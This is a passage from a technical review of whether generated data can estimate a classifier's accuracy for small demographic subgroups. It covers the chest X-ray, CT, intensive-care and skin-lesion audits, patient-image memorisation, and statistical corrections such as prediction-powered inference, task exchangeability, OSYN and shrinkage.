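For the rarest groups, the published 95% intervals help show how much of the error is noise. They averaged 0.095 wide for the reference sample, 0.110 for CompDiff and 0.167 for the small real sample. Dividing a width by 3.92 gives a rough standard error. If CompDiff's estimate and the reference had no bias and only that much independent noise, they would differ by about 0.03 on average. The observed difference was smaller, at 0.023, so the audit found no clear bias in CompDiff's estimates for these groups. A bias of 0.01 or 0.02 could still go unnoticed.

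The same calculation for the small real sample gives an expected difference of about 0.04, but the observed difference was 0.074. The sample's intervals were probably too narrow, a common problem with so few cases. Six X-rays are also unlikely to include both a positive and a negative case for each of 14 findings. If the average left out findings without both, the small-sample and reference averages sometimes covered different findings.

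For Asian women aged 60 to 80, for example, the estimated AUROC from 51 real images was 0.878, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.93. The reference sample of 211 images gave 0.783, which lies outside that interval. CompDiff's cohort gave 0.777, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.82. A tester relying on the 51 real images would have considerably overestimated the classifier's performance for this group.

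In the intensive-care study, Ibrahim and colleagues averaged the errors over all subgroups, without separating small groups from large ones. They also tried two other generators, the original TimeAutoDiff and a diffusion model called TimeDiff.

| Data and task | Small real sample | TimeAutoDiff | TimeDiff | Enhanced TimeAutoDiff | Subgroups in which the enhanced version beat the real sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
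| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 76% |

The enhanced version reduced the average error by 33% to 43%, less than the "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract. All the published percentages of subgroups are multiples of 4, which fits 25 subgroups but not 32. Some subgroups may have been too small to score, since AUROC needs at least one patient with each outcome.

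The gain was largest for deaths in MIMIC-III, where the real samples were weakest. About 8% of the patients died, so the small samples for all 32 subgroups together contained roughly 280 deaths, or about nine per subgroup. The gain also depended on the generator. In eICU, the original TimeAutoDiff beat the small real sample in only 48% of subgroups for deaths and 44% for long stays. For the enhanced version, the researchers chose among nine combinations of penalty strengths separately for each dataset and task. A tester without a large real sample would have much less data for this tuning.

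### A correct ranking with incorrect scores

A tester may only want to know which subgroups the classifier serves worst. The CT study measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between subgroup i's positions in two rankings of n subgroups, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The generated cohort ranked the subgroups by MCC in the same order as the reference sample, a correlation of 1.00. The small real sample's correlation was 0.61. For recall, the share of true cases that the classifier detects, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.68.

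Only seven of the ten subgroups had enough data for this comparison. Seven subgroups can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the perfect match is very unlikely to be luck. The gap between 1.00 and 0.61 is less impressive, because moving one subgroup four places and swapping two neighbours is enough to produce it. On a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, the generated cohort's correlation was only 0.43.

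Ibrahim and colleagues also report an ordinary correlation of 1.00 between the scores for the two sexes. This doesn't show how close the scores were, because a correlation between two pairs of unequal numbers is always 1 or −1.

As in the face recognition test described earlier, generated data can rank subgroups correctly and still get their scores wrong. Suppose three subgroups have true MCCs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the generated cohort scores each of them 0.18 too low, which is about the average error in the study's larger subgroups. With a pass mark of 0.85, all three would fail when two should pass.

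A correct ranking is also weak evidence that the images show people in the requested age bands. The age classifier mentioned earlier placed 37% of the images in this cohort in the requested band, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five bands. If the classifier was right about every mismatch and the mismatches were spread evenly over the other four bands, a true 10-point gap in accuracy between two bands would shrink to about 2 points, but the order of the bands would not change.

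The label mix might also have helped produce the correct subgroup order on MCC. Even if the classifier worked equally well for everyone, subgroups with unbalanced diagnoses would tend to have lower MCCs, and a generated cohort with the same mix would reproduce that order. But the mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because recall doesn't depend on it and the recall ranking was also perfect.

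### Agreement on one measure but not on another

In the X-ray study, Ibrahim and colleagues also compared whole generated cohorts with the standard test set of 7,039 images. For eight common labels, the classifier's overall AUROC on CompDiff's images was within 0.010 of its value on the real ones. The underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with disease that the classifier labels "No finding", was off by 9.7 percentage points for CompDiff, 23.5 for RoentGen-v2 and 28.4 for FairDiffusion.

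Unlike AUROC, the underdiagnosis rate depends on a decision threshold. If generated images raise or lower every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but the underdiagnosis rate can change a lot. A tester therefore can't rely on a close match in AUROC to estimate how many sick patients a classifier will miss.

Close agreement for the whole population doesn't guarantee close agreement for subgroups. For deaths in MIMIC-III, the enhanced generator's overall AUROC was off by 0.006, but its average error in the subgroups was 0.081. For long stays in eICU, the errors were 0.003 and 0.028. Part of the difference is noise, because the reference sample also has few members of the rarest groups.

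Generated records can also be good for training but less suitable for testing. In predicting deaths in eICU, a classifier trained on TimeDiff's records came within 0.003 AUROC of one trained on real records when both were tested on real patients. When a classifier trained on real patients was tested on TimeDiff's records, its AUROC was off by 0.019, about six times as much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that generators smooth out rare patterns. A classifier can adapt to smoothed data during training, but the classifier in an audit is fixed, so its errors change when the rare patterns disappear.

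### When the generator has seen the reference patients

Ibrahim and colleagues drew the reference sample for the CT audit from a pool of 87,798 images. The pool combined the 62,829 images used to train the generator with 24,969 others, which included extra patients from the small subgroups. They split the pool by patient, putting about 80% of it in the reference sample and 20% in the small real sample. No patient was in both samples, but the generator had trained on patients from both.

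The second set had only 24,969 images, so at least 46,068 of the 71,037 reference images, or 65%, came from the generator's training data. The share could be as high as 88%, and a random split would give about 72%. The share was probably lower in the smallest subgroups, because the second set had extra patients from those groups. In the intensive-care study, all of the reference data came from the generator's training data.

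Overlap can make a generator look accurate because it may reproduce chance features of the very patients used to judge it. Let σ² be the variance of a single patient's result, N the number of reference patients and b the generator's bias. Let λ be the extent to which the generator reproduces the reference sample's chance features, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Ignoring other noise, the expected squared error measured in the audit and the error against the truth are

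$$E_{\text{measured}} = b^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad E_{\text{true}} = b^2 + \lambda^2\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

In the extreme case, a generator only copies its training patients, and the reference sample consists of those same patients. Suppose a subgroup has 80 reference patients and a small real sample of 20, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80%. The copies would match the reference accuracy exactly in every subgroup, giving a rank correlation of 1.00, but would typically differ from the true accuracy by 4.5 points. The small real sample would typically differ from the reference by 10 points, because both contain sampling error.

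Medical image generators copy patients' images in practice. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on knee and brain MRI scans, CT scans of coronary arteries, and chest X-rays. To find copies, they trained a network to recognise an image even after rotation, flipping or a slight change in contrast. They first measured how similar each training image was to its closest match among other real images. A generated image counted as a copy if it was more similar to a training image than 95% of those closest matches were. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training data, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies.

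Most of these training sets had only 242 to 1,000 scans, and the models had no conditioning. But even with 10,000 X-rays for training, 54.5% of the generated images were copies. Dar and colleagues found that more training data, a smaller network and random alterations to the training images reduced copying, while training for too long increased it. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) reports that radiologists' assessments supported these findings. Other types of generator also copied patients, but their poorer image quality made the copies harder to recognise.

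The CT generator had far more images, but they came from only 644 patients, and neighbouring images of the same patient look very similar. Ibrahim and colleagues left checks for copying to later work. Their generator can't have copied everything, because a perfect copy of the reference sample would not have produced MCC errors of 0.178. Partial copying could still have made the errors smaller than they would be with new reference patients.

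A more basic problem is that a tester with the data these studies had wouldn't need a generator. The CT classifiers had not trained on the 62,829 images used to train the generator, so the tester could have run them on those images directly. The intensive-care classifiers and their generator had also trained on different patients. Neither audit tests what a generator could do with only the small sample.

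The X-ray audit avoids the direct overlap because Ibrahim and colleagues excluded the 28,174 reference images from training, tuning and model selection for both the generators and the classifier. They say explicitly that the patients in their standard test set were separate too, but for the reference set they mention only separate images. If some patients had X-rays in both the reference set and the data used to develop the models, a weaker form of overlap would remain.

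Even here, the generator had more real data than the small sample. If the split kept the groups in proportion, CompDiff trained on about 237 X-rays of Asian women aged 60 to 80, compared with 51 in the small sample. A developer might well have such images but be unable to test the classifier on them because it was trained on them. A generator could use them to produce new test images. The developer would have to check that these don't resemble the training images so closely that the test is too easy. The audit covered one classifier from a single training run, so it can't show how much the errors would vary with another.

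### Groups missing from the training data

A generator may also have to produce images of a group it has never seen, so CompDiff encodes the patient's attributes separately from the clinical text. In an ordinary prompt, the same text encoder processes both the demographic words, such as "80 year old Asian male", and the clinical findings that follow. The demographic words take up about 29% of a typical prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that including them made the images less realistic, while leaving them out made it impossible to control the patient's sex and age.

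CompDiff removes these words from the prompt and encodes the patient in four steps:

1. It turns age, sex and race each into a separate vector. Age is a continuous number, while sex and race are categories.
2. Small networks combine the vectors in pairs, and another network combines the three results.
3. From the combined vector and the separate ones, CompDiff makes four tokens, one for each attribute and one for the combination. The image generator receives them alongside the tokens for the clinical text.
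4. During training, additional networks try to predict age, sex and race from the tokens. Their errors count as a penalty, so the tokens have to retain this information.

With vectors e for age (a), sex (s) and race (r), the second step is

$$h = g\big(f_{as}(e_a,e_s),\; f_{ar}(e_a,e_r),\; f_{sr}(e_s,e_r)\big)$$

where f and g are the small networks. CompDiff learns the vector for "Asian" from Asian patients of all available ages, and the treatment of age from patients of every race, so it can combine a race and an age that never occurred together. The pairwise structure turned out not to be essential. A plain network of the same size worked about as well, provided that the separate encoders, separate tokens and prediction penalty remained. When a single vector represented all the attributes together, a classifier could identify the requested sex only half of the time, which is no better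 than guessing.

To test unseen combinations, the researchers removed eight groups from the training data before training the generators, then repeated this with eight other groups. The first eight were Asian women and men aged 18 to 40, and Asian, Black and Hispanic women and men over 80, so every patient over 80 left in the training data was White. The second eight were Asian patients aged 40 to 80 and Hispanic patients aged 18 to 40 or 60 to 80, divided by sex and age band.

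The researchers trained each generator three times on each version of the data. CompDiff had the lowest average Fréchet inception distance in all 16 groups when the features came from a network trained on medical images. Its average lead over RoentGen-v2 was statistically significant, but its lead over FairDiffusion was not quite significant. With features from the usual Inception network, CompDiff was best in 12 of the 16, and neither average lead was significant.

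The two radiologists whose average ratings appear in the previous section also compared images of the withheld groups side by side. In each of 96 assessments, a radiologist chose the most realistic of a set of three X-rays for the same clinical description, without knowing their sources. They chose CompDiff's image in 48% of the sets that included one, FairDiffusion's in 37% and RoentGen-v2's in 7%. A real X-ray replaced one of the generated images in 12 sets, and the radiologists chose it 11 times. In sets with both CompDiff and FairDiffusion images, they preferred CompDiff 44 times and FairDiffusion 35 times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

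The radiologists were co-authors of the study. Both assessed the same set only four times, which is too few to measure how well radiologists agree. They judged whether the images looked real and matched the clinical findings, but not whether the patients appeared to have the requested age, sex or race.

For the audit, the researchers trained new versions of the generators on data split to preserve the demographic mix, instead of withholding these groups. The audit therefore supports using CompDiff for groups that are rare in its training data, but not for groups that are absent. A generator that builds Asian patients over 80 from younger Asian patients and White patients over 80 cannot learn how disease differs in the combined group. If the classifier fails because of such a difference, the generated patients are unlikely to reveal the failure.

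### Results from a separate team

Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, which shares no authors with the other three studies. They trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 images from ISIC, a public archive of skin photographs, and generated 850 melanoma images for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type, 81,600 in all. They ran three published classifiers on these images and on real melanomas from the MILK10k collection. The next table gives the share of melanomas that each classifier detected.

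| Classifier | Men, generated | Men, real | Women, generated | Women, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 6.0% | 24.3% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| MelaNet | 67.1% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 54.2% |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 42.7% | 37.3% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The generated images correctly showed which sex each classifier performed worse on, but always understated the gap. For MelaNet, the gap was 1.2 points on generated images and 8.8 on real ones. For DeepGuide, it was 1.1 and 6.2 points. A tester who allowed a gap of up to 5 points would have passed both classifiers on the generated images and failed both on the real ones.

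The results by skin type agreed less well. Dermatologists grade skin from type I, which burns most easily, to type VI. All three classifiers did worst on type IV in the generated images, but in the real images two did worst on type I and one on type V. No classifier did best on the same type in both sets. Since the classifiers shared a worst type only on the generated images, the generated images of type IV may be the cause. However, the real collection covers the skin types unevenly, so its ranking is uncertain.

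DeepGuide was trained on a different image collection from the generator, while the other two classifiers were trained on ISIC images. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such audits are most reliable when the classifier and the generator are trained on images from the same source. They advise testers to check that a classifier detects a reasonable share of generated cases before comparing groups. DeepGuide would fail that check, but MelaNet would pass it, even though most of the gap between men and women was missing from its results on generated images.

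## Can a few real examples correct the error of many generated ones?

The medical audits measured the error of generated slices against large samples of real patients. A tester with only 40 real examples might try the same thing on a small scale: find the gap between the classifier's accuracy on the generated slice and on the 40 real examples, then subtract it. But this gives

$$\hat{A}_{\text{gen}} - (\hat{A}_{\text{gen}} - \hat{A}_{\text{real}}) = \hat{A}_{\text{real}}$$

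The generated slice cancels out, leaving only the accuracy on 40 real examples. A correction can improve on that estimate only with further information that connects the generated data to the real data.

### Subtracting the average error of a cheap estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a situation in which real inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce. Suppose a platform has 10,000 unlabelled messages about disabled people, and people have labelled 40 others chosen at random. A second model guesses, for every message, whether the hate speech classifier judged it correctly. Let z be this guess, from 0 to 1, and let y be the true score, which is 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. With n labelled and N unlabelled messages, the estimated accuracy is

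$$\hat{A}_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{z}_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-y_i)$$

where the z̃ⱼ are the guesses for the unlabelled messages. The first term is the cheap estimate, and the second is its average error on the labelled messages. If the guesses average 90% on the 10,000 messages and 88% on the 40, but the classifier was right on only 80% of the 40, the estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%. On average over many samples it equals the true accuracy, however poor the guesses are. The 95% interval is

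$$\hat{A}_{PP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{z-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_z}{N}}$$

With a large N, the width depends almost entirely on how much the error z − y varies. Good guesses make the interval narrower than the one from the labels alone, but bad guesses make it wider. If z and y vary equally, the break-even point is a correlation of 0.5 between them. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by giving the guesses a weight λ:

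$$\hat{A}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n + \lambda(\bar{z}_N - \bar{z}_n)$$

Setting λ to 0 ignores the guesses, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The software chooses a value from the data. When N is very large, the best value is the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of z.

Both versions assume that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same population, although Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover some kinds of shift between the two. Wholly generated inputs break this assumption. The first section's example was women over 80, some with ordinary records and some with complicated ones. If the second model's guess for each kind of record equals the readmission model's exact accuracy on that kind, the guesses have an average error of zero on real patients, so there is nothing to subtract. If the generator produces the two kinds in equal numbers, the estimate is still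 60% instead of 80%, because the real labels correct the guesses but not the mix of inputs.

### Pairing each generated text with a real one

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, solve this problem by having a language model write a new text based on each real text, labelled or not, and then label the new text. Each real text then has a generated counterpart that tends to resemble it.

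They combine the data by the generalized method of moments, which describes the unknown quantities by equations that must hold on average. They applied it to regression coefficients, but for a classifier's accuracy the equations would be

$$E[s(y-\theta)]=0, \qquad E[s(\tilde{y}-\eta)]=0, \qquad E[\tilde{y}-\eta]=0$$

Here s is 1 for a labelled text and 0 for an unlabelled one, y is the classifier's score on the real text, and ỹ is its score on the counterpart. The tester wants to estimate θ, the accuracy on real texts, and uses η, the average score on the counterparts, only to help do that. Because θ appears only in the first equation, which uses only labelled real texts, a biased generator can't change what the method estimates.

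The calculation has two steps. The first solves the equations with equal weights, which makes θ the ordinary average over the labelled texts. The second measures how closely y − θ and ỹ − η vary together and uses this to reweight the equations. For a simple average, the result has the same form as in *PPI++*:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda(\bar{\tilde{y}}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\tilde{y}}_n)$$

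Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of the labelled texts, 70% of their counterparts and 75% of all counterparts. Because it does worse on the labelled texts' counterparts than on counterparts overall, the labelled texts were probably slightly harder than usual. With λ = 0.7, the method therefore raises the estimate from 80% to 83.5%. This works even if every counterpart is harder than its original, because the adjustment only compares counterparts with other counterparts.

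Byun and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on four questions, such as whether hedging makes a request seem more polite, using two kinds of regression for each. The full version, which also used GPT-4o's guesses about the real texts, had the lowest mean squared error in all eight comparisons and reduced the error by more than half when few texts had labels. Its intervals kept their coverage and were narrower than the other methods' in seven of the eight. Estimates from synthetic data alone were strongly biased. Adding the generated texts to a version of *PPI++* gave no improvement in five of the eight comparisons, so the gain depends on how the method combines the sources. The guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and they warn that intervals may miss the true value too often when labels are extremely scarce.

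The method also needs many unlabelled real texts. If the tester has already labelled every real example, all the counterparts are counterparts of labelled examples, and the correction is zero. This is the case for the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data, since the hospital already knows whether each of them returned. Pairing helps when a subgroup has many members but few labels, as with messages on a large platform, but it can't make up for having few members.

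### What 40 real examples can become

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between scores on real examples and on their counterparts. With the best weight and m unlabelled real examples, n labelled ones are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{m}{n+m}}$$

As m grows, this approaches n/(1 − ρ²), the limit that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives for prediction-powered estimates. For 40 labelled examples and a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives these values.

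| Unlabelled real examples with a counterpart | Labelled examples that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 53 |
| 400 | 72 |
| 4,000 | 78 |
| No limit | 78 |

At 80% accuracy, going from 40 to 78 examples lowers the standard error from 6.3 to 4.5 points. Generating millions more examples wouldn't lower it further, because the counterparts' scores account for 49% of the variation in the real scores (0.7 squared), and only more real labels can average out the other 51%.

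A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach when each score is either right or wrong. If the classifier misjudges 8 of the 40 real examples, it would also have to misjudge the generated counterparts of about 6 of those 8, but of only 2 of the other 32. If it instead misjudges the counterparts of 3 of the 8 and 5 of the 32, its overall accuracy on the counterparts is the same, but the correlation is only 0.22, and the estimate is only as precise as one from 42 real examples alone.

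A low correlation can even make the estimate worse, because the tester has to estimate the weight λ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this cost exceeds the benefit. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited unlabelled pool, the variance relative to that of the plain average is

$$1-\rho^2+\frac{1+\rho^2}{n-1}$$

The last term is the cost of estimating λ. The next table shows its effect with 40 labels.

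| Correlation | Effective sample size, best weight known | Effective sample size, weight estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 51 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 73 |
| 0.9 | 211 | 169 |

The correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.16 for 40 labels, 0.24 for 20 and 0.50 for six. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the labels and calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This raises the thresholds to 0.24 for 40 labels, 0.35 for 20 and 1 for six. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the correction can't help with six labels. These thresholds are approximate because right-or-wrong scores aren't normally distributed.

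*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from simulations in which a language model scored 1,000 items and people labelled 15 to 200 of them. When ρ² was below about 0.2, the model's scores reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of less than 1.25. The paper recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63. Gains can be small in practice too. When Li used language models to help compare versions of AI agents, the correction narrowed the interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks, about as much as nine more labels would.

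### Limiting the harm from bad generated data

Another approach is to use generated data freely but limit how much error they can cause. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The standard method, conformal prediction, scores how badly the true label of each real calibration example fits the classifier's output. It then sets a cutoff that nearly all of these scores fall below and, for a new example, lists every label that scores within the cutoff. With fewer than 19 real examples, this method can guarantee 95% only by listing every possible label.

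Bashari and colleagues take the cutoff from generated examples but use the real scores to limit how far it can move. With 15 real examples, 1,000 generated ones and the settings from their experiments, their formula picks the generated cutoff or the largest real score, whichever is higher. A new real example has at most a 1 in 16 chance of scoring above all 15 others, so coverage is at least 93.75%, whatever the generator produces. The guarantee requires only that the new case comes from the same population as the real calibration examples and that tied scores are not a problem.

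The first experiment tested the method on 30 classes of photographs, with 15 real and 1,000 generated images for each class. Using only the real images made the prediction sets too large to be informative, while using only the generated ones left coverage below 95% for some classes. The combined method stayed within its guaranteed limits and gave smaller sets than the real images alone. A second experiment, on American medical survey data, used 15 people from each age group, and its coverage came close to the 90% target. Its "synthetic" data came from real people in an earlier round of the survey, so it doesn't test a generator.

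Prediction sets don't tell a tester whether a classifier is accurate enough to pass. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to hypothesis tests, which can. Suppose that a classifier passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that its accuracy is above 80%. The tester also chooses a looser level, such as 10%, and runs three tests:

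1. Test the real examples at 5%.
2. Test the real examples at 10%.
3. Test the real and generated examples together at 5%.

The classifier passes if it passes the first test or both of the others. A classifier that should fail has at most a 10% chance of passing, even with a useless generator. Using generated data adds 5 points to that limit.

The possible benefit is just as limited. With 40 real examples, an exact test at 5% allows up to three errors, and one at 10% allows up to four. The generated examples can therefore change the result only if the classifier makes exactly four errors. With five errors it fails, no matter how many generated examples the tester has or how good they are.

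### Learning the gap from earlier tasks

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, need no real data from the subgroup under test. They learn the size of the generator's errors from earlier tasks for which both real and generated data exist:

1. Calculate an interval from generated data for the current task, as if the data were real.
2. For each earlier task, calculate an interval for the gap between the real and the generated result.
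3. Sort the lower ends of these gap intervals and take a low value, then sort the upper ends and take a high one.
4. Add these two values to the ends of the interval from step 1.

If the first interval runs from L to U, the corrected one is

$$[L+\hat{\Delta}_L,\; U+\hat{\Delta}_U]$$

This can shift the interval as well as widen it. If a generator usually overstates accuracy, the whole interval moves down. The method needs task exchangeability, meaning the current task is like one more random draw from the same collection as the earlier tasks. The tester sets an error allowance for each of steps 1, 2 and 3, and the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the three. If the tasks are only roughly exchangeable, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far they are from exchangeable, which a tester without real data can't measure.

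Tan and Zrnic tested the method on survey answers simulated by language models and on AI models whose answers another model had rated.

| Quantity estimated | Tasks tested | Target coverage | Coverage with the correction | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of social groups, by respondents' party | 33 | 85% | 97% | 3% |
| Approval of the president, by party and region | 48 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
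| How often people prefer an AI model's answers | 73 | 90% | 100% | 19% |

The correction made nearly useless intervals valid, but some were very wide. In the first experiment, the median width was 29.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. For comparison, the Wilson interval from 20 real examples in the first section is 34 points wide, but at a higher confidence level.

Two of these experiments estimate results for subgroups, but under favourable conditions. In the first, the earlier tasks used the same questions, put to the same political groups four years before, each with at least 435 real respondents. A tester with 20 women over 80 usually has no such history and would have to learn the gap from larger subgroups. Larger subgroups are poor substitutes if the generator's error depends on a subgroup's size, as it seemed to in the CT and X-ray audits. With an allowance of 5% in step 3, the method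 also needs at least 39 earlier tasks to give a finite interval. With the five race groups in the Adult data, a tester could learn from only four while testing the fifth, and the guaranteed coverage would be below 60%.

Li's experiments show that a correction measured on one system can increase the error on another. Li measured the errors a language model made when judging one version of a coding agent, then used them to correct the model's verdicts on the next version. The correction raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

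A tester with some real examples can combine them with this method by calculating one interval from the real data and another from the earlier tasks, then keeping only the overlap. For 95% coverage overall, each interval could have 97.5% coverage. Tan and Zrnic point out that this can gain far more than the three-test method if the generator is good, but only if the exchangeability assumption holds.

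### Error bounds for a generated test set

OSYN, the method of Hoang Thanh and colleagues described in the section on tables, sets a lower limit on the true error rate E by dividing the data into K regions around real examples. With a very large number of generated examples, the limit approaches

$$E \ge E_{\text{gen}} - \varepsilon - B, \qquad B=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i^2}$$

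Here E_gen is the error rate on the generated examples and wᵢ is the share of them in region i. The distance ε is how often, on average, the classifier gets only one of the two right when a generated example is paired with a real one from the same region. B allows for chance in the choice of real examples, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The theorem also assumes that the generated examples are representative, in that they fall into the regions in the same proportions as real ones.

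To raise this limit, OSYN selects from 15 rounds of 50,000 candidates. If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, it prefers generated examples u with a high value of

$$\ell(u)-|\ell(u)-\ell(s)|$$

where s is the real example in the same region. If the classifier gets s wrong, this is 1 for generated examples it also gets wrong and −1 for the others. If the classifier gets s right, it is 0 for every candidate. After ideal selection, E_gen − ε is therefore the share of generated examples in regions whose real example the classifier got wrong. That is just the real error rate with each real example weighted by wᵢ, and the proof of the theorem implies that no selection can exceed it. The generated examples thus supply the weights, but no new evidence of errors.

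Hoang Thanh and colleagues used test samples of 500 real examples, 200 of them from the rarer class, although that class made up only 12% to 24% of the full datasets. The table gives error rates for a gradient boosting classifier. The bootstrap column gives a lower limit calculated from the 500 real examples alone.

| Dataset | True error | OSYN | Bootstrap | Unselected generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
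| Credit | 17.4% | 13.0% | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Bank | 9.7% | 8.5% | 20.8% | 18.4% |
| Adult | 13.4% | 10.9% | 15.0% | 14.2% |

Every OSYN figure is below the true error, as a lower limit should be, and every bootstrap figure is above it. But the unbalanced sample was bound to make the bootstrap less accurate. A tester who knew the real class shares could correct for this by reweighting the 500 examples, without a generator. On the Adult data, the unselected examples came closest to the true error.

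In these tests, the generator had also trained on the large real sample used to define the true error. Other runs on the bank data used generators trained on a small dataset. For a neural network with a true error of 10.5%, the unselected output of two such generators gave error estimates of 35.5% and 41.3%, while OSYN gave 9.3% and 8.7%. OSYN is evidently much less sensitive to a bad generator, as expected if its evidence of errors comes from the real examples.

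For a small subgroup, the limit is too loose to be useful. The next table gives the smallest possible B when each region contains one real example and δ is 20%.

| Real examples | Subtracted for chance |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 14.2 points |
| 20 | 20.1 points |

If a classifier misjudges 4 of 20 women over 80, equal weights give a limit of about zero, which every classifier satisfies. Larger regions with several real examples each would make the distance ε easier to estimate but would also increase it. In a region with a 20% error rate, two random members have different outcomes 32% of the time, so the limit would be negative even with a perfect generator. The regions have to be small enough that the classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong within each one, and 20 people are too few to fill enough of them. Hoang Thanh and colleagues themselves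 recommend several hundred labelled examples.

### Which methods have researchers tried on subgroups?

Two of the methods have been applied to subgroups, but neither experiment estimated a classifier's accuracy on a small one.

| Method | What it needs besides labelled real examples | What it gives | Tests on subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | Many unlabelled real inputs | An estimate and interval | None in the original experiments, which included astronomy and genomics |
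| Paired real and generated texts | Many unlabelled real texts | An estimate and interval | None; the tests were on regression coefficients |
| Synthetic-powered predictive inference | Generated examples of any quality | Prediction sets | Age groups, but without generated people |
| Three-test method | Generated examples of any quality and a looser error level | A pass or fail | None; the tests included protein structures and comparisons of AI models |
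| Task exchangeability | Many similar earlier tasks with real data | An estimate and interval | Political groups, with hundreds of real respondents in earlier tasks |
| OSYN | A good generator | A lower limit on the error rate | None; the tests used whole datasets |

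## What else can measure a small subgroup?

A tester can also estimate a classifier's accuracy on a small subgroup without generating any examples. Some methods also use the classifier's results on real examples from other groups, and others find more real members of the subgroup. Generating test data to estimate accuracy is worth the trouble only if it gives better estimates than these simpler methods.

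### Shrinking a noisy score towards the average

The simplest way to borrow is shrinkage, a form of the partial pooling described earlier. It moves a slice's noisy score part of the way towards the average of all groups, which often makes it more accurate. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues derive, known as empirical Bayes, the estimate for group a is

$$\hat{\mu}_a = \mu + w_a(Z_a-\mu), \qquad w_a = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_a}$$

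Here Zₐ is the slice's own score, nₐ is its size, μ is the average over the groups and σ² is the variance of a single result. The spread τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies. The tester estimates τ by measuring how much the slice scores vary and subtracting the variation that sampling alone would cause.

In the earlier example of misleading borrowing, the readmission model was 75% accurate on women over 80 but scored 90% on the generated slice. Suppose the average over groups is 90%, τ is 5 points, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the model happens to score exactly 75% on the real slice.

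| Women over 80 in the slice | Weight on their own score | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 84.6% |
| 100 | 74% | 79.0% |
| 620 | 95% | 75.8% |

Shrinkage has the same effect here as adding σ²/τ² = 36 imaginary examples, on which the classifier is 90% accurate, to every slice. With 20 real women, the result is closer to the truth than the generator's 90%, but still almost 10 points too high. Both methods borrow from other groups, but with shrinkage we can calculate how much from the formula. For 20 women, 64% of the estimate comes from the average. We can't read off the same figure for a generator because its borrowing is spread over the settings of a neural network.

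The gain from shrinkage depends on how unusual the group is. With 20 women, shrinkage would cut the typical error from 8.0 to 4.3 points if the true accuracy were 85%, but at 75% it would raise the error from 9.7 to 10.2 points. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on educational assessments, describes the same problem in very small groups, where heavy pooling improved the coverage of the intervals but increased the error when the group differed from the others in the pool.

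### Pooling groups that share an attribute

A single average is a crude thing to borrow from. The diabetes data contain only six Hispanic women over 80, but many other women, Hispanic patients and people over 80. Herlihy and colleagues use all of them in a method called structured regression, which builds up a group's accuracy from separate effects:

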